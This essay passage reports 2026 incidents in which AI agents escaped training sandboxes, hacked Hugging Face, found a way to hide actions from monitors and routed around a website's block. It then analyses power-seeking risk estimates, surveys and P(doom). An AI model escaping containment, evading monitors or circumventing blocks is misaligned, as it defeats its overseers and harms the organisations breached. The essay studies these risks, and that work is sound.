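Detection got faster. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September 20 escape within minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people stepped in, according to the complaint summarized in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the complaint's claims, but if this one is right, the slow step had moved from noticing the problem to fixing it. Two hours would be fast enough for nearly any fault in ordinary software,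 but an agent that could work several times as fast as a person might do a lot in that time.

Reporting rules do little about slow detection. A European code of practice gives AI providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider that takes two months to notice an incident therefore hasn't missed a deadline. The code also does not clearly cover misbehavior that does no measurable harm, such as when OpenAI agents filled an abandoned wiki with their posts. Outside researchers made that case public, Gizmodo reports, and OpenAI then conceded that standards for disclosing such incidents were overdue.

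### What the September pause achieved

During the pause, OpenAI tested its defenses by having teams of AI agents try to escape the restricted environments in which its models train. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents got out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI repaired what they found and resumed training on October 1. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether there are more difficult routes.

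One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they hadn't released a new version. As a result, almost nobody had the correction for months.

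METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses in a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations have not verified this.

OpenAI also reportedly shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. This is probably the best example of correction on record from 2026, since the company found the fault before customers had the model. OpenAI held the model back even though doing so gave competitors an opening.

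Pressure on OpenAI increased on November 16, when California sued the company, alleging that it had failed to protect the public from its agents' hacking abilities. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has. The same week, OpenAI named four outside assessors that would get access to its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

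### Engineering faults or lucky warnings?

A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, argues that the incidents came mostly from flaws in oversight and engineering, which companies can reduce with known methods such as properly isolated test environments and continuous monitoring. It adds that hackers have so far used AI to apply traditional techniques faster or with more sophistication.

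Much of the record fits this reading. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes both the Anthropic and the Google breaches to misconfigured test environments that gave models internet access. Google's model got in by guessing passwords and using exposed login details. At Hugging Face, one flaw revealed files containing credentials and another let an outsider run code on the company's machines. Security teams have known about such weaknesses for decades. The damage was also limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks.

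Cotra accepts that the environments were weak, but told Axios that concentrating on securing them is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they still have the same motives. Suppose, for illustration, that a test environment has 40 unknown holes and that agents have a 2 percent chance of finding any given one each month. The chance that they find at least one in a month is 55 percent. Closing half of the holes lowers it to 33 percent, but if the next model is twice as likely to find each remaining hole, it goes back up to 56 percent.

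Cotra's argument applies only to systems that look for holes. A weakly agentic system would go through a gap if its usual route happened to lead there, and it would stop when someone closed the gap. By contrast, when a website blocked the agent seeking hospital data, the agent searched until it found another way in. It was strongly goal-directed for as long as the task lasted. The engineering reading is therefore largely correct for weakly agentic AI, because each repair lasts. With patchily agentic AI, such as the models of 2026, repairs to the environment help only for a while, and a lasting correction would also have to change what the models try to do.

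The timing and targets of the warnings were also fortunate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people, and the company had the skill to reconstruct about 17,600 of their actions. Most of the other incidents involved public statistics or test systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that similar failures could easily occur in financial markets. An agent there could do serious damage before anyone finished reading its logs, even if it dropped its goal when the task ended.

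Warnings that come by luck can still be useful if companies act on them, and the pauses suggest that they sometimes do. But OpenAI's teams had seen agents take unexpected actions and break out of test environments as early as May, and that warning didn't prevent the attack in July.

### Incidents nobody has found

Companies can report only the failures they have found, and that number has grown as they have searched. OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It had publicly listed 19 incidents by mid-October and 27 by the time California sued. The state says OpenAI privately admitted to more than 80 incidents. The company has notified over 100 organizations of unauthorized activity and is still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters'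 *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks AI incidents reported anywhere, counted 11.3 a day in the month to August 7, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. AI may have misbehaved more in the summer, but people were also using it more and looking harder for problems, especially after the news about Hugging Face, and we can't tell from the count how much each of these contributed.

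Slow detection can also make recent months look better than they were. Suppose a company has ten incidents every month, and finds five within a day and the other five after four months. At the end of December, its list for June shows ten incidents and an average delay of about two months, while its list for December shows five incidents, all caught within a day. Incidents seem to have halved and monitoring seems to have improved, although neither has changed. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the summer, so some of its improvement is probably real, but we will not know how much until there has been time to find the autumn incidents that take longer to detect.

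Independent searches could give a better idea of how many incidents have been missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. If OpenAI found 20 incidents in a set of records, outside assessors found 15 without seeing OpenAI's list, and five were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 20 × 15 / 5 = 60, of which 30 would still be undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if some incidents were hard for both searches to find, such as those in which an agent had hidden its actions well.

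## How far do probability estimates depend on AI being goal-directed?

Carlsmith ended his 2021 report by putting a probability on each of his six premises, in each case assuming that the earlier ones were true. Multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He therefore estimated a roughly 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent without revising the six figures.

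Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on these numbers. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. Multiplying the probabilities is still useful because it shows how changing the estimate for one premise affects the total.

### Cutting one premise

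Carlsmith gives an 80 percent probability that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. He expects planning and an understanding of power to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many tasks that people will want AI to do. He also thinks training might produce these abilities even if developers don't want them. The other 20 percent mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do the same work without forming an APS system, much as Drexler imagined.

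Someone who finds Drexler's picture more likely might give the incentives premise a probability of 20 percent, which would lower Carlsmith's estimate to about 1.3 percent. That is a large drop, but the estimate leaves out disasters in which AI gives power to the wrong people or goes wrong without seeking power, and lowering the premise's probability does not reduce those risks.

Even for power-seeking AI, 1.3 percent is probably too low. The product is a minimum, because a catastrophe could happen with one of the premises false. For example, researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity although hardly anybody wanted to buy them. An appendix to the report gives a rough idea of how much weight Carlsmith puts on such cases. It shortens the argument to three premises and doesn't assume strong incentives, so he lowers his probability that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than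 dangerous but attractive ones from 40 to 35 percent. For the two figures to agree, that probability must be about 15 percent when incentives are weak:

0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35

If the later premises keep their probabilities, including the cases with weak incentives raises Carlsmith's original total from 5.1 to 5.6 percent and the total after the cut from 1.3 to 3.2 percent. The 15 percent is very rough because it comes from round numbers. The later premises would probably also become less likely if few people wanted APS systems. Still, doubts about incentives should lower the risk by less than simple multiplication would.

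Two forecasters can reach the same total while doubting different premises and disagreeing about what AI will be like. A forecaster who expects companies to build many capable planners, each with goals that last only a day, has no reason to change the 80 percent. She should instead lower the probability that power-seeking grows until it has disempowered nearly everyone. Cutting that from 40 to 10 percent also gives about 1.3 percent.

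### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. In 2023, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) the same questions. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with the superforecasters' medians and with those of two philosophers, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad.

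| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Tarsney | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 55% | 75% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 50% | 0.1% |
| High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| Nearly everyone permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% |
| An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 80% | 98% |
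| Overall | 5% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares, another reviewer, put the overall figure above 77 percent. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems, and more pessimistic about making them safe. Their overall estimate was lower because they doubted that power-seeking would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that it would spread to the whole world.

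Thorstad is the only one in the table who thinks strong incentives are unlikely, but his total would still be below one in a million if he had put 80 percent on them. His 2026 paper on power-seeking helps to explain his other figures. He writes that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI could likewise have reasons to seek power but hold back because of other things it cares about.

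Goal-directedness may affect the estimates more than these figures suggest, because a system can meet Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning only during a single task. Doubts about lasting goals therefore tend to affect the estimates for the later premises. Carlsmith lists the possibility that a system's goals are short-term as one reason power-seeking might not do high-impact damage.

The superforecasters' estimates also depended heavily on how the question was asked. Their six medians multiply to only 0.2 percent, but their median for the whole argument was 1 percent. These figures can differ because the forecaster in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on another. On a simpler question, they gave a 6 percent chance that out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level ability) would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if people built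 it by 2070. Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' view, partly because their written arguments had not persuaded him and partly because nobody knows how good they are at forecasting so far ahead.

### The other half of the calculation

To estimate the whole risk, we have to add what could happen if the agency premise is false. Let *A* be the claim that some advanced AI systems will be strongly goal-directed, and *C* an existential catastrophe caused with or by AI. Then

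P(*C*) = P(*A*) × P(*C* | *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*C* | not *A*)

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if strongly goal-directed systems exist and 2 percent if they don't. If there is a 50 percent chance that they will exist, the total risk is 5 + 1 = 6 percent. If new evidence lowers that chance to 10 percent, the total is 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 percent. The chance that such systems will exist has fallen by a factor of five, but the risk has only roughly halved. Even if it were certain that nobody would ever build one, the risk would still be 2 percent.

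In this example, the total risk can't fall below the risk without strongly goal-directed AI, however much we doubt the agency premise. The table shows how the total changes if we keep the 10 percent and vary this floor.

| Risk without strongly goal-directed AI | Total if *A* is 50% likely | Total if *A* is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
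| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The agency premise accounts for nearly all the risk in the top row and makes no difference in the bottom row. The argument that weakly agentic AI carries negligible existential risk implies that the risk from such AI is no higher than in the top row.

Few people who estimate the overall risk of an AI catastrophe say how much their estimate depends on AI being strongly goal-directed, and readers can't work this out from the total. Suppose two people both put the overall risk at 10 percent and the chance of strongly goal-directed AI at 50 percent. One thinks the risk is 20 percent if AI is strongly goal-directed and zero if it isn't, while the other thinks it is 10 percent either way. If both later decide that strongly goal-directed AI is only 10 percent likely, the first should lower the total to 2 percent and the second should keep it at 10 percent.

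Such totals are popularly called "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom". A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *stop talking about p doom* similarly proposes replacing P(doom) with two estimates, the probability of AGI and the probability of doom if AGI arrives. That would separate people who expect AI progress to stall from people who expect it to go well. It still wouldn't separate people who fear AI systems with their own goals from people who fear what humans will do with obedient ones.

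### Why AI turned out to be weakly agentic

The risk without strongly goal-directed AI is an average over different worlds. In some, AI research has stalled and no system is capable enough to help a terrorist or dictator much. In others, AI is superhuman at engineering and persuasion but takes all its goals from users. Suppose the two kinds of world are equally likely, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent in the stalled worlds and 3.5 percent in the highly capable ones. The average is 2 percent, as in the first example.

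Suppose AI keeps getting more capable without developing lasting goals. That would be good evidence against the agency premise, but it would also rule out the scenarios in which AI progress stalls. If the probability of the agency premise falls to 10 percent, the total risk is 1 + 0.9 × 3.5, or about 4.2 percent, instead of 2.8 percent. People who lower their estimate because AI seems to be staying tool-like may therefore need to consider whether the same evidence makes misuse more likely.

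Dividing AI into strongly goal-directed systems and everything else also hides patchily agentic systems. An estimate could instead include a separate term for each kind of system. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance of strongly goal-directed systems, a 50 percent chance that the most agentic systems are patchy, and a 40 percent chance that all systems are weakly agentic. If the risks in these cases are 10, 4 and 2 percent respectively, the total risk is 1 + 2 + 0.8 = 3.8 percent, and more than half of it comes from the patchy case. The most capable models of 2026 seem to be patchily agentic, so estimates shouldn't fold this middle group into the risk "without" agency.

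Estimates for the agency premise are comparable only if people agree on whether it is about models or whole systems. Someone who counts a tool run in a loop with its goal in a text file as strongly goal-directed will put the premise close to 100 percent, while someone who counts only the model might put it at 10 percent, even if they agree about every danger.

### Why the routes don't simply add up

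One way to estimate the risk that would remain without strongly goal-directed AI is to list the routes to catastrophe that don't need it, estimate the probability of each and add them. For example, if the routes were engineered pandemics, world war and permanent dictatorship, each with a 1 percent chance, the total would be 3 percent. If the routes were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be just under 3 percent.

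But the routes share causes. A frantic race between great powers would make war more likely, weaken safeguards against weapons and give rulers a reason to watch everyone. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 2 percent chance of such a race, that each of the three disasters then has an independent 50 percent chance, and that none can happen without a race. Each disaster has a 1 percent chance overall, and adding these gives 3 percent. The chance of at least one is 2 percent × (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>), or 1.75 percent, so adding the routes overstates the risk by about 70 percent.

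Shared causes also reduce how much we gain by preventing one kind of disaster. In this case, preventing every engineered pandemic would lower the chance of disaster only from 1.75 to 1.5 percent, because the race would usually lead to another disaster anyway. Similarly, if competition and poor oversight are what would make strongly goal-directed AI dangerous, a world that avoids such systems but keeps those conditions is still exposed to other disasters. The formula accounts for this correctly only if the risk without strongly goal-directed AI includes disasters that would have happened later had an AI not taken control first.

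### What surveys have asked

Surveys usually ask for a single probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those in technical AI research put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at around 7 percent, while those in philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields put it at around 20 percent. Researchers who thought the subject was silly may not have replied.

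In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked a different question. They sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to imagine that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability of each of several explanations:

- a single hostile superintelligence that takes over the world
- many AI systems that learned in training to seek influence, as in the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*
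- AI systems pursuing easily measured goals that people don't really care about, as in the first part
- a war made worse by AI
- deliberate misuse outside such a war
- something else

The median for each of the five named explanations was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "something else" was 20 percent. (Medians for separate questions need not add up to 100.) The median total for the three explanations involving misaligned AI was 50 percent. Respondents disagreed so much that every explanation got 70 percent or more from at least one of them. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their probability for the hostile superintelligence since entering the field.

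The survey is six years old, but it suggests a way to estimate the minimum risk without strongly goal-directed AI. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 10 percent and attributes a quarter of it, or 2.5 percentage points, to war and misuse. If those disasters are equally likely with or without strongly goal-directed AI, the risk without it is at least 2.5 percent.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did not ask whether the AI in each explanation was goal-directed, though, and some of the explanations could involve either strongly or weakly agentic systems. The measurable-goals story could involve weakly agentic systems, but Christiano said he hadn't meant it that way. War and misuse could also involve strongly agentic weapons or assistants. Nearly all the respondents worked at organizations concerned with AI risk, so their views may differ from those of other researchers.

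AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group in 2023. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median estimate as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher estimates. The audience at the public event in the title, held at Harvard, gave a mean of about 50 percent on a slightly changed version of the question, probably in large part because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

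Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey, apparently the one AI Impacts published in September 2026. A quarter of the researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. The median estimate was 10 percent, twice the 2023 median, though a change in wording or in who replied could explain part of the rise.

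These questions ask only for a total probability, so a researcher who fears a rogue superintelligence and one who fears an engineered virus could both answer 10 percent. Some respondents might also not count a permanent dictatorship as the disempowerment of the human species, since the dictator is human, even though he would disempower nearly everyone else. Their answers would then omit one of the main existential risks that remain if AI has no goals of its own.

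### Estimates from 2026

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of the personal estimates that AI researchers gave in public in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and because only Williams's assumes that no such measures are taken.

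Longer lists mix even more definitions. Grey and Segerie list estimates from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They warn that "doom" means extinction to some people and permanent disempowerment to others.

None of these totals divides the risk by route. The philosopher Will MacAskill comes closer. He puts the existential risk from an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent and names coups by humans as a separate existential problem, but gives no number for them. The economist Noah Smith recently raised his estimate tenfold. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* (Shapira), an interview about the change, Smith describes his main scenario as much worse than COVID-19, and agentic AI is among his reasons. We therefore can't tell from his new total how much he would lower it if AI stayed weakly agentic.

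Other writers describe the routes to catastrophe separately but attach no probabilities. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* treats misuse, such as cyberattacks and attempts at bioweapons, as a crisis risk that could kill people but would not end civilization. This implies that misuse sets a very low minimum for existential risk and a much higher one for catastrophic risk.

A 2025 RAND report also supports a low minimum estimate for the probability of extinction. According to The Sociable's *RAND Wargames To See If AI Could Wipe Out Humanity*, the report concludes that AI could threaten extinction only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled important physical systems, could operate without human maintainers, and could persuade or deceive people. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) notes that in the biological scenario, people rather than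 autonomous AI would oversee and carry out the attack. A person could therefore supply the objective, but the other conditions would be hard to meet with AI tools alone. RAND's conditions concern extinction, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a lasting dictatorship is.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI, starting with losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They forecast a chance of under 0.5 percent that AI kills about a billion people by 2030, and under 5 percent by 2050. Their forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5 percent. The figures Harford gives for AI don't separate misuse from loss of control, and a disaster that killed a billion people might not be existential.

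### The case against the numbers

"p(Doom) Is Stupid", a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, argues that p(doom) estimates distract people from the ways AI could actually do harm. Its two writers think software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage", because governments, terrorists and criminals can use it as a tool. They also think new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the useful remedies are familiar too. They don't claim expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from exaggerated ones.

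They also object to making extinction the standard. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but such a war could still kill hundreds of millions, perhaps billions. They consider "misalignment" incoherent because people apply it both to a model that follows a request to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks the rules to finish a harmless task.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the method. They describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, such as the accident records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can also use a theory of how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will respond. That leaves personal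 judgment, which a government can't easily justify to citizens who have to bear a policy's burdens.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with John Graunt's 1662 finding that about 36 of every 100 children in London died before the age of six, which anyone could check against the parish records he used. Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?* does accept p(doom) percentages, as long as everyone understands that they express confidence rather than odds like those of a lottery.

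These criticisms are right about the totals. Hubinger's 10 percent and Carlsmith's 5 percent are not measurements, and the 2 percent in the example above has no better foundation. But the formula is useful even without accurate numbers. Whatever figures someone chooses, the total can't be lower than both the risk with strongly goal-directed AI and the risk without it. Anyone who says that the danger disappears because AI has no goals is therefore claiming that the risk from AI without goals is close to zero, and we can ask for their reasons.

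The Breakthrough Journal essay gives reasons to think that the risk of catastrophe, at least, is not close to zero. It calls for examining particular pathways, and one way to do that is to estimate the risk with and without strongly goal-directed AI. Its claim that misuse deserves more attention than extinction also requires some judgment of likelihood, even a vague one. Its complaint about the term "misalignment" is fair when the word covers both an AI disobeying a request and an AI obeying a bad one, but treating misuse as a separate category removes the confusion.

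A reader commenting on Hanania's article argues that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same response, because both are far too high. Uncertainty about the size of the risk may therefore matter less than the critics suggest for deciding whether to act at all. But the best way for a government to divide its effort between, say, screening orders of synthetic DNA and preventing AI models from acquiring lasting goals depends on how much of the risk would remain without such goals.

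Forecasters could partly test how much the risk depends on goal-directed AI by studying smaller harms. Whenever AI contributed to a loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, investigators could record whether a person intended the harm, whether the system pursued the outcome persistently, and whether it resisted attempts to stop it. After enough cases, we would know how often serious accidents happen without strongly goal-directed AI. We would learn less about existential risk, because an AI waiting for a chance to take permanent control would have little reason to cause a smaller disaster first.
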